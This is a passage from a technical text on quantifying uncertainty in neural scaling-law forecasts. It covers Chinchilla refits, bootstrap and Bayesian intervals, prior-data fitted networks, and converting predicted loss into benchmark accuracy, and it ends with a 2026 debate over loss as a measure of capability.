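Suppose the two exponents, 0.454 and 0.513, give the same optimal model size at some compute budget. If compute then grows by four orders of magnitude, the optimal sizes differ by a factor of 10^(0.059 × 4), or about 1.7. Over the same extrapolation, the standard error of 0.018 gives a 95 per cent range of about a factor of 1.4 either way. The original interval implied an uncertainty of about half a per cent.

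The number of tokens per parameter is even more sensitive. It scales as C^(1 − 2a), so the factors of 1.7 and 1.4 become about 3.0 and 1.9.

At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants give an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues trained the model with 20, the ratio that their other two methods supported. The refitted formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens at that budget, a ratio of 18, which is close to the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the real model. The refit therefore removed a contradiction that could easily have been mistaken for a flaw in the formula.

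Long extrapolations are still uncertain. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that their fit is consistent with an optimal ratio of anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the optimal model could therefore have anywhere from 2 trillion parameters (at the low ratio) to 650 billion (at the high one).

Even a standard error of 0.018 understates the uncertainty in a, because the estimate also depends on which runs the analyst keeps. With the five outliers included, α is 0.345 and β rises to 0.452, which gives an a of 0.567. (The replication reports 0.512 for this fit, but that does not match its own exponents.) *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* fitted 217 of the reconstructed runs, all below 10²¹ FLOPs, and got values of a from 0.557 to 0.567, depending on the measure of error. All of these values lie above the 95 per cent interval around 0.513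 (0.478 to 0.548). When extrapolating over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, using 0.567 instead of 0.513 makes the recommended model 1.6 times as large.

### Three points

With very few points, a bootstrap can produce only a few distinct fits. A straight line fitted to resamples of three points can have at most four different slopes, one for each pair of points and one for all three. One resample in nine draws the same point three times and gives no slope.

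Cagnetta and colleagues had this problem when estimating γ, the exponent for how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. On Wikipedia text, only the first three points of their curve had clearly settled, and they used those to estimate γ at 0.265. They called a bootstrap of three points "essentially degenerate" and added a fourth point to calculate an error of 0.016. They described this error as uncertainty from the choice of fitting window rather than ordinary statistical error.

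This approach is sensible but rough. Four points allow at most 19 different slopes, and the fourth point was less settled than the others, so the 0.016 mixes noise with a possible change in slope. More data of the same kind would not necessarily shrink it, as they would a standard error.

The choice of fitting window matters even when there are more points. The same researchers measured how loss falls with the amount of training data, using simple children's stories. The first five points gave a 95 per cent bootstrap interval of 0.177 to 0.195 for the exponent, and the first twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175. The intervals do not overlap, although the second fit includes all the points in the first. The slope probably changes along the curve, as their theory predicts once models reach the limit of their context length, but each bootstrap assumed a single slope within its window.

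### Errors that every refit shares

A bootstrap shows how much the estimate would change with different noise or a different sample of runs. It refits the same functional form each time, so it cannot show that the form is wrong. In a parametric bootstrap, the fitted curve generates all the simulated data, so its form is correct for every simulated dataset.

The five-run example used earlier to compare curves shows how far off the interval can be. The true loss at x = 10,000 was 1.85, and the pure power law predicted 1.35. Resampling its residuals gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Correcting for the small sample widens this to 1.12 to 1.64, which still excludes the true loss. Resampling shuffles the residuals and so removes the pattern that showed the curve was missing a floor, which is why an analyst has to inspect them before bootstrapping. Fitting several families of curves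 to each resample also helps.

Bootstrap intervals also miss errors in the inputs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2 per cent from counts calculated from the models' listed dimensions. Refitting with either set leaves the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately changed the counts. Multiplying them all by a constant hardly changed α, but adding a constant to each raised α from 0.199 to 0.481 as the constant went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters. That change is 14 times the bootstrap standard error in the replication. These constants are extreme for a set whose smallest model has 42 million parameters, but smaller errors of this kind do occur, for example when researchers disagree about whether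 to count embedding parameters.

The fitting method can also add bias. The second method in the Chinchilla paper fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes the parabola's lowest point as the best model size. A parabola is symmetric, but the true curve is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal, so the estimated best size is wrong. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tested this on simulated data with no noise. With Chinchilla's exponents and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, the estimate of the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs was 5 per cent too low. With one exponent three times the other, it was 23 per cent too low. More runs on the same grid would narrow the bootstrap interval without removing this bias.

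On the published training runs for Meta's language model Llama 3, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60 per cent higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. If the direct fit is right, using the parabola method would waste about 6.5 per cent of a 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP training budget, or $1.4 million. Most of the discrepancy disappeared after the researchers removed runs far from the lowest point and budgets where the losses barely curved.

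## Bayesian forecasts and the work the prior does

A bootstrap uses only the runs in the dataset. A laboratory usually has other information, such as the exponents of its earlier models and the typical noise between repeated runs. A Bayesian forecast can include this information as a prior. When there are only a few runs, the prior can affect the forecast as much as the runs do.

### The model for a scaling curve

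Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, write out a Bayesian version of the power law with a floor. With compute as the scale, it is

ln Lᵢ = ln(E + A·Cᵢ^(−α)) + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from Normal(0, σ²)

The four unknowns are the floor E, the height A, the exponent α and the noise σ. All four must be positive, so Chen and colleagues give the logarithm of each a normal prior, wide enough to cover the plausible values. For example, a normal prior on ln α with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 gives α a median of 0.14 and a 95 per cent probability of lying between 0.02 and 0.96.

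The likelihood is the probability of the observed losses for given values of the unknowns. Since the errors are independent, it is a product with one normal density for each run. Writing θ for all four unknowns together, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ)

The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecast for a new loss L* over this posterior:

p(L* | data) = ∫ p(L* | θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

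Software draws several thousand values of θ from the posterior and calculates the curve's loss at the target scale for each. The middle 95 per cent of these losses is the credible interval for the typical loss. Adding a random error of size σ to each loss gives the interval for a single run.

When C is in FLOPs, independent priors on A and α can constrain the slope by accident, even if the prior on A seems harmless. This is because A is then the reducible loss at one FLOP. If α changes by 0.01 while A stays the same, the reducible loss at 10^18.5 FLOPs changes by a factor of 1.5. A prior on the reducible loss at a scale in the middle of the data is safer, and the analyst can judge that loss more easily.

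### A prior on the exponent, with four runs and with forty

Suppose a laboratory has four runs, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and wants to forecast the loss at 10²². As in the earlier examples, the floor is known to be 1.80, the fitted exponent α is 0.10 and the noise is 0.01 in log₁₀ units of reducible loss. The least-squares estimate of α then has a standard error of 0.013. Earlier model families suggest a prior for α with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.01.

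With normal errors and a normal prior, the posterior mean of α is a weighted average of the prior mean and the fitted value, each weighted by one over its variance. With four runs, the prior gets 64 per cent of the weight. If the laboratory repeats each run until it has forty runs in total, the prior's share falls to 15 per cent.

| Runs | Prior on α | 95% interval for the typical loss at 10²² FLOPs |
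|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flat | 2.44–2.79 |
| 4 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 2.50–2.71 |
| 40 | Flat | 2.54–2.65 |
| 40 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 2.55–2.65 |

The prior makes the interval 40 per cent narrower with four runs and 8 per cent narrower with forty. It can also pull the forecast in the wrong direction. If the prior's mean were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the central forecast would fall by 0.08 nats with four runs and by 0.02 with forty.

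A prior on the noise can matter even more. If σ is unknown and has a flat prior, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval from four runs rises from 1.96 to 4.30. A few repeated runs from an earlier project would remove most of that increase.

Forty runs outweigh the prior here only because the floor is known. In the earlier ten-run example over three decades, estimating the floor raised the standard error of α to 0.034. Repeating those ten runs to make forty would only halve it, to 0.017. The prior above would then carry about three times as much information about α as the forty runs, and because α and the floor are closely linked, it would largely determine the floor as well.

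### Sampling, and why chains get stuck

When the floor is unknown, the posterior has no simple formula, so analysts usually sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In the basic version, the sampler starts at one set of parameter values and proposes a small random change. If the posterior density is higher at the new values, it accepts the change. If the density is lower, it accepts with probability equal to the new density divided by the old, and otherwise stays where it is. Over a long run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. Analysts discard the first steps, called the burn-in, because they depend on the starting point.

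More efficient samplers use the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. Chen and colleagues recommend one called the No-U-Turn Sampler because it handles strong correlations between the parameters well. Correlations matter because the plausible curves usually lie along a long, thin ridge in parameter space. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped such a region for a simulated scaling law and found that it was also curved, so a sampler taking short steps in random directions moves along it slowly. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) also uses the No-U-Turn Sampler to fit scaling laws for chemistry models, with a burn-in of 2,000 steps.

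Multiple modes (peaks of the posterior) are a worse problem. A flat stretch of losses may be the floor or only a plateau, so the posterior has one peak for each explanation, with almost no plausible curves between them. A chain that starts near one peak may never reach the other, and the resulting interval will then be too narrow because it covers only one explanation.

Starting several chains from widely separated points can reveal the problem but not solve it, because the share of chains that end at each peak depends on where they started as well as on how plausible the peak is. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) instead weights the chains by how well they predict data left out of the fit. This gives a usable forecast, although not one based on the exact posterior.

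### Prior-data fitted networks

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on made-up curves. It avoids sampling for each new dataset.

1. Draw a curve from the prior by choosing a family, its constants and the amount of noise at random.
2. Cut the curve at some point. The part before the cut plays the role of the observed runs.
3. Have the network give a probability distribution for each later point, and adjust it to raise the probability of the true values.
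4. Repeat with many more curves, over a million in the larger projects.
5. Give the finished network the real runs and read off its forecast, which takes one pass and a fraction of a second.

The output approximates the posterior predictive distribution because of how training is scored. Many synthetic curves start out nearly the same and then diverge. The early part of such a curve does not determine the rest, so the network scores best on average by spreading its probability across the possible continuations in proportion to how often each occurs. That spread is the Bayesian forecast under the prior that generated the curves. The analyst only has to simulate from the prior, not write down a formula for its density, which makes complicated priors practical.

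In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) built the first prior-data fitted network for extrapolating learning curves. They used it to predict the later part of a single training run from the earlier part. On 10,000 curves drawn from the prior, a small version of the network forecast slightly better than the best of their MCMC runs with the same prior. The network took 0.006 seconds per curve, while MCMC took 103 seconds.

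The approximation seems to be a minor source of error. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared networks for classifying rows of a table against long MCMC runs under the same prior, and found only a small gap, which was largest for dataset sizes rare in training. The paper counts separately the error from having limited data, which would affect even an exact Bayesian forecast, and the error from real problems that don't resemble the prior.

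*Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) points out that a network's forecast combines uncertainty about the underlying curve with the noise of a single observation. The forecast therefore gives a prediction interval but no separate interval for the typical loss.

### Forecasting scaling curves with a network

Lee and colleagues designed a prior for scaling laws and trained a network on 1.6 million curves drawn from it. Some of the curves fall smoothly, some fall in two to four segments with breaks between them, and the rest fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent. Each falling segment is either a shifted power law or an initial-plateau law.

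They tested the network on 72 curves from image classification, 44 from language tasks, 192 from a large collection of language models and 16 showing double descent. They compared it with ordinary and MCMC fits of the five curve families, and with Adriaensen and colleagues' network. They used three scores, the first of which was the log error from the earlier comparison of curve families. The second, the log-likelihood, is the average log of the probability density that a forecast gave to the true values, so it penalises intervals that are too narrow or too wide. The third, the calibration error, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence levels and the observed frequencies.

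| Curves | Log error: network / best fitted curve | Log-likelihood: network / best MCMC model | Calibration error: network / best MCMC model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tasks | 0.028 / 0.041 | 3.33 / 3.02 | 0.051 / 0.038 |
| Language tasks | 0.019 / 0.022 | 2.77 / 2.53 | 0.115 / 0.124 |
| Large language-model collection | 0.027 / 0.041 | 2.79 / 2.73 | 0.062 / 0.099 |
| Double descent | 0.034 / 0.047 | 2.57 / 1.25 | 0.083 / 0.168 |

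On the image tasks, the broken power law was the best fitted curve and the initial-plateau law was the best MCMC model. The difference in log-likelihood means the network assigned about 36 per cent more probability density to the true values, but the initial-plateau model was better calibrated on these tasks.

The network's biggest advantage was on double descent. When the observed part of a curve ends while the error is rising, a fitted broken power law extends the rise indefinitely. Every such rise in the network's training data was followed by another fall, so the network predicted a fall.

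Even the network's calibration is not especially good. The average squared gap between its stated confidence and the observed frequency is 0.051, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 23 percentage points. If Lee and colleagues averaged this score curve by curve, as they did the other two, the score exaggerates the miscalibration, because errors at neighbouring points on a smooth curve tend to be in the same direction.

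Simpler models predicted better than the network on three of the four groups of language tasks. In machine translation, the MCMC version of the initial-plateau law had a log error of 0.014, compared with 0.025 for the network. On next-word prediction, an ordinary fit of the same law had an error of 0.0009, compared with 0.0013. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tests, the paper reports an error of 0.020 for the network, but its overall average implies about 0.010. Both figures are worse than the best MCMC model's 0.008. The network's lead in the language average comes entirely from 24 curves for small GPT-style models.

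Lee and colleagues suggest that the more complicated shapes in the prior hurt the forecasts because these tasks follow simple curves. When they removed the rising segments from the prior, the average language error fell from 0.019 to 0.015, but the error on double descent rose from 0.033 to 0.051. Adriaensen and colleagues' network, whose prior describes single training runs, had an error of 0.115 on the next-word curves, about a hundred times that of a power law with a floor. The choice of prior mattered far more here than the quality of the approximation.

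Two details of the comparison favour the network. Lee and colleagues adjusted its prior by hand until the synthetic curves looked like real ones, so its scores slightly overstate its performance if those real curves included the test set. They also limited the MCMC chains to 150 samples so that they would take about as long as the network. Running the chains for up to 3,000 samples brought only marginal gains, although Lee and colleagues excluded the chains for the broken power law that failed to converge.

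### The rule against further breaks

A rule in the training procedure narrows every forecast from falling data. In a synthetic curve with several falling segments, the cut always lies in the last one. In a double-descent curve, it lies in the rising segment or the final fall. The training data therefore never include a curve that is falling at the cut and breaks again later. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because they judged that breaks after a fall were too hard to predict, and that allowing for them would make the forecasts excessively uncertain and less accurate.

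The network's intervals are therefore conditional on the current segment of the curve continuing. The paper acknowledges one failure among the double-descent examples it illustrates, on a curve that was still falling at the cutoff and then turned upwards.

This condition is reasonable for a laboratory extending a settled training recipe by a factor of two or ten. Most of the benchmark's curves test extrapolations of about that length, and the rule probably helped the scores. But a frontier forecast may cover several tenfold increases in compute, and the risk of a break grows with distance. Suppose each tenfold increase carries a 10 per cent chance of a break, and a break always moves the loss outside the interval. Over three such increases, the chance of no break is 73 per cent, so a 95 per cent interval would contain the result only about 69 per cent of the time.

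A prior that allowed for later breaks would widen the intervals, but the small runs could not determine by how much. The break probability would have to come from the record of similar curves or from judgement. Reporting that probability next to the interval conditional on no break is clearer than blending the two, because readers can then substitute their own figure. Leaving the probability out amounts to setting it at zero, which is hard to defend for a long extrapolation.

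### Averaging over curve families

A Bayesian analysis can include several families of curves and weight their forecasts:

p(L* | data) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(L* | data)

Here pₖ is the forecast from family k. Its weight wₖ is proportional to the family's prior probability multiplied by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on that family's parameters. A family whose curves mostly miss the data gets little weight, even if its best curve fits perfectly, so the method penalises needless flexibility.

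The weights depend on the priors more than analysts may expect. If the data determine one of a family's constants well, doubling the width of that constant's flat prior hardly changes the family's forecast. But it halves the family's marginal likelihood, and therefore its weight relative to the other families.

In the earlier five-run example, two families fitted the data within the noise and predicted losses of 1.85 and 1.99 at 10,000 times the smallest scale. With equal weights, their average is 1.92, which neither family predicts. The full distribution has two peaks, so reporting only the mean hides the disagreement.

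Averaging over families often helps. Lee and colleagues' network had a log error of 0.064 on the image tasks when trained only on shifted power laws, and 0.050 when trained only on initial-plateau laws. Training on both, still without breaks, reduced the error to 0.038. But averaging assumes that one of the families is right. If none is, more data will usually shift nearly all the weight to the least bad one.

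### Pooling exponents across model families

Earlier model families are the obvious source of a prior for the exponent. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) found that families of language models scale differently, but often similarly enough to predict a new model's loss from a single model of the same architecture and scaling parameters estimated from other families.

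The strongest form of pooling gives every family the same exponent. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* does this for several types of model trained on insurance data, with separate heights for each type, and warns that the pooled curve will miss changes of regime. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and fixes the exponents in advance, then fits three heights and the floor to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. This amounts to a prior of zero width, so the intervals include no uncertainty about the exponents. The paper also discarded the number of early points that gave the smallest uncertainty, which favors narrow intervals.

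A hierarchical model is a compromise. It treats each family's exponent as a draw from a shared distribution:

αⱼ is drawn from Normal(μ, τ²)

The model estimates the mean μ and the spread τ from the data, along with each family's exponent. Exponent estimates for families with few runs move towards μ, while those for families with many runs stay close to what their own runs give. Setting τ to zero gives every family the same exponent, and a very large τ is equivalent to fitting each family separately.

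The prior for a new model family's exponent should include the variation between families as well as the uncertainty in their mean, μ. Using only the uncertainty in μ is a common mistake, which *Hierarchical Bayesian physics-augmented neural networks for populations of hyperelastic laws* (2026), a study of how materials stretch, calls the pooling trap. More measurements reduce the uncertainty in the average law but not the differences between specimens. Suppose eight earlier model families have exponents averaging 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, ignoring fitting error. The standard error of the average is 0.0035, but the standard deviation for a ninth family's exponent is about 0.011, so a prior based on the standard error would be three times too narrow.

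Even a correct hierarchical model assumes that the new family resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Frontier laboratories often change their recipes because they hope to scale better. The old exponents are then a weaker guide, and τ should be larger than their spread suggests. Analysts can at least check whether the old families agree. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) sets up such a test by comparing a fit that shares one exponent per model type across all datasets with one that leaves each exponent free.

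### Comparison with the bootstrap

The credible and confidence intervals were identical in the seven-run straight-line example at the start, and a bootstrap gives nearly the same interval with enough runs. For curved formulas, the intervals agree only approximately, but the agreement improves with more data if the formula is right.

With few runs, the methods can differ a lot, because a Bayesian analysis with a weak prior includes uncertainty about the noise level, which a residual bootstrap leaves out. A strong prior can make the Bayesian interval narrower than the bootstrap interval, but this is an improvement only if the prior is sound. Refitting with a second plausible prior is a quick way to check how much the forecast depends on the prior. If the forecast changes enough to affect the decision, the runs are not enough to settle the question.

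When the formula is wrong, both methods centre on the curve in the chosen family closest to the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the two kinds of interval then differ even in large samples, and that credible intervals lose their guarantee of coverage. He also notes that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not. Resampling whole runs can still give the right spread for the closest curve, but the true curve may differ from it. *M3* (2026), which fits a scaling law to 20 runs of a model of financial markets, describes its bootstrap intervals as conditional on the assumed form.

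A posterior probability has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues forecast whether seven changes to an advertising model would each reduce its full-scale loss by at least 0.05 per cent. They used a flat prior and a power law without a floor. After four small runs, the probabilities were on the wrong side of 50 per cent for four of the seven changes. One change, which did reduce the loss, had a probability of 0.1 per cent after four runs and 99.3 per cent after five. After six runs, all seven forecasts were right. With three constants to fit, four runs leave almost no data for estimating the noise, so such extreme probabilities were not justified.

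Raising the likelihood to a power w below 1 is a partial remedy that makes each run count for less. Jewson reviews several ways of choosing w. With a flat prior, lowering w widens the intervals (w = 0.25 roughly doubles their width) without moving their centres, so a pure power law fitted to data with a floor would still predict too low a loss.

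## From predicted loss to predicted ability

All the intervals so far have been for loss, but companies and governments usually want to know what a model will be able to do. The usual forecast has two steps. A scaling law predicts a large model's loss, and a second curve, fitted to existing models, converts that loss into a task score. The conversion adds its own error, and over part of its range it also magnifies any error in the predicted loss.

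### The two curves

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a study of how to clean web text for training, is a typical example. It fits a power law with a floor to the losses of models with up to about one billion parameters, then fits an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy. Together, they predict how accurate a larger model would be if trained on each version of the text. Predicting loss first helps because loss changes smoothly, while test accuracy is noisy and moves in steps.

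The S-shaped curve is usually logistic:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here p is the accuracy and L is the loss. The midpoint m is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right, and k sets how steep the curve is. For multiple-choice tests, analysts compress the curve so that its lowest value is the score a model would get by guessing.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* points out that this method assumes average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and that the relationship is logistic. If either assumption is wrong, the usual interval will not reflect the resulting error.

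### How the errors combine

The log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal k(m − L). An error in the midpoint therefore has the same effect as an error of the same size in the loss, with the sign reversed. If the two errors are independent and k is known, the standard error of the log-odds is k·√(SE(L)² + SE(m)²). The slope of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which gives

SE(p) ≈ k·p(1 − p)·√(SE(L)² + SE(m)²)

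The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when accuracy is 50 per cent, but about 0.026 when accuracy is 97.3 per cent or 2.7 per cent. The same error in loss therefore shifts predicted accuracy nearly ten times as much in the middle of the curve as near either end.

Suppose that the curve has steepness k = 12 and midpoint m = 2.0, and that the predicted loss is 2.00 with a standard error of 0.03. Near the midpoint, each 0.01 nats of loss changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent range for the loss is 1.94 to 2.06, which corresponds to accuracies from 67 down to 33 per cent. If the midpoint also has a standard error of 0.03, the combined standard error is 0.042 and the accuracy range widens to 27–73 per cent.

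| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | 95% range, error in loss only | 95% range, error in loss and midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 97% | 95–99% | 93–99% |
| 1.85 | 86% | 75–92% | 69–94% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 33–67% | 27–73% |
| 2.15 | 14% | 8–25% | 6–31% |
| 2.30 | 3% | 1–5% | 1–7% |

The narrow ranges in the top and bottom rows can mislead. At a loss of 1.70, the error in loss alone means the failure rate could be between 1.3 and 5.2 per cent, a fourfold range. If a job needed twenty such answers to all be correct, and errors were independent, its success rate would be between 34 and 76 per cent.

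Uncertainty in the steepness has no effect at the midpoint but matters further from it. If k has an independent standard error of 2, the 93–99 per cent range in the top row widens to 89–99 per cent.

The errors in the predicted loss L and the midpoint m may not be independent, because analysts often fit both curves to the same small models. An error that raises every measured loss by the same amount shifts L and m equally, so it cancels out of the forecast. Other shared errors can make the forecast worse. Resampling whole models and refitting both curves each time accounts for this dependence.

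Uncertainty about the loss floor greatly widens the range of predicted accuracy. In the earlier ten-run example, the forecast loss at 10²³ FLOPs was 2.43 nats, give or take 0.04 with a known floor and 0.20 with an estimated one. For a task with its midpoint at 2.43 and k still 12, predicted accuracy is 38–62 per cent with the known floor and 8–92 per cent with the estimated one.

The midpoint may also be hard to estimate from the small models' scores. On a test with 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 2.7 per cent has a sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points. If all the small models score this low, the analyst must locate the steep part of the curve from results that are mostly noise.

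### How regular the link is

Many studies have found that loss is a useful guide to task performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) review this work in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and note that models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform equally well even if they differ in size or amount of training data. Performance can be nearly linear in the loss after a transformation, such as taking an exponential.

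To find out how often this happens, they re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a period of little progress.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. When they measured loss on code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

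Even the same task can show different trends in different experiments. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both the 2024 study and a later one, Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in the later one. The earlier study offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the later study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

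Multiple-choice tests show why a lower loss does not always mean a higher score. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the most probable wrong answer 0.30, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the same two answers 0.42 and 0.45. The loss on the right answer falls from 0.92 to 0.87, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer.

Average loss also counts every token equally, although some tokens matter much more to a task than others. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives this as a reason to weight tokens differently. It trained two series of models with the same architecture on different data, and models with equal compute scored differently on HellaSwag and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier task scores instead of the average loss.

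### A direct fit from compute to accuracy

Other researchers have found much more regular behaviour. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They left loss out and fitted accuracy, Q, directly to training compute:

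−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

This curve is also S-shaped. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7 per cent of the measured accuracy. The relative error ranged from 0.6 per cent on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4 per cent on LBPP, a programming test.

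They also compared this direct fit with two-step forecasts.

| Method | Average relative error on larger models |
|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% |
| Direct broken power law | 2.7% |
| Two-step, logistic | 6.4% |
| Two-step, straight line | 6.7% |

This comparison probably covers only five multiple-choice tests, although the paper describes the figures as averages over all the benchmarks. The two direct figures exactly match the averages for those five tests in the paper's detailed results.

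Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger two-step errors to compounding, because the loss-to-accuracy curve amplifies mistakes in the predicted loss. The formula above makes this plausible. But on average the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less closely than the direct curves, so the shape of the two-step curves may explain part of the difference. Direct fits are also more sensitive to errors where the curve is steep. A 10 per cent error in −ln Q changes accuracy by about 3.7 points when accuracy is 37 per cent, but by only half a point when it is 95 per cent.

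### Why the findings disagree

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Forecast from | Loss on held-out text | Training compute |
| Curve | Straight line after transforming the loss | S-shaped |
| Training data | Several collections | One mixture for the main results |
| Evidence of regularity | Close fit to the line | Small errors on larger models |

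Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of curve. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden rise as irregular because an S-shaped trend is hard to extrapolate, but an S-shaped formula can fit such a rise once it has begun. Some of their 28 failures may therefore result from using a straight line.

Krajewski and colleagues also made the problem easier by leaving out scores within five percentage points of chance, because those scores were noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a level of compute that varies by task. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance, so there was no trend to fit. Scores on eight of the other tasks rose more than ten points above chance and followed the curve well.

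Averaging over tasks can also make performance look more regular. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the 2024 study that supplied the 46 tasks found a nearly linear relationship for average error across tasks. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but noted that larger models could do worse on individual problems. Irregularities in separate tasks can partly cancel in an average, so a good forecast of the average does not guarantee a good forecast for any one task.

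The two sets of results are compatible. A laboratory can forecast scores on a familiar benchmark fairly well at several times the compute if scores are already clearly above chance and the training recipe stays the same. On a new task, a simple trend may well not hold. The 39 per cent figure for how often one does comes from one collection of tasks and would differ for another. Neither study provides calibrated prediction intervals, so the size of a typical error is known better than the chance of a large one.

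### Loss as a measure of capability

Most of these experiments tested models straight after pretraining. The systems that companies release have usually also gone through reinforcement learning, and in late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how much we can infer about such systems from loss.

Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. A measure of how well a model predicts should then track progress across many abilities at once. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he also associates a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's test data with groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

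There are also practical arguments for using loss. 机器之心's Chinese account of the exchange, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Pachocki as saying that loss does not reach a maximum score as ordinary benchmarks do, may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but is struck by how well it still matches perceived performance.

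Kaplan replied in December that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
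| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

This is the original source of the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Later accounts, such as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), repeat the scores of 127 and 149 without naming the scale. Epoch AI, which created the index, publishes scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, with a 90 per cent interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. Anthropic's 149 for o3 is about 2 points above Epoch's score, a small difference next to the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch finds that the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. At that rate, 22 points is about 19 months of progress.

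No curve that converts loss to capability could fit these four models. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have different scores (130, 132.9 and 140.5), though all three have a loss of 0.279, measured on different test data from OpenAI's.

This is strong evidence against using pretraining loss alone to compare finished systems, but weaker evidence against using loss to compare models that receive the same later training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, which is consistent with Pachocki's argument, though two models cannot establish a trend. Pachocki also proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, so the two scientists disagree less than a choice between two numbers would suggest.

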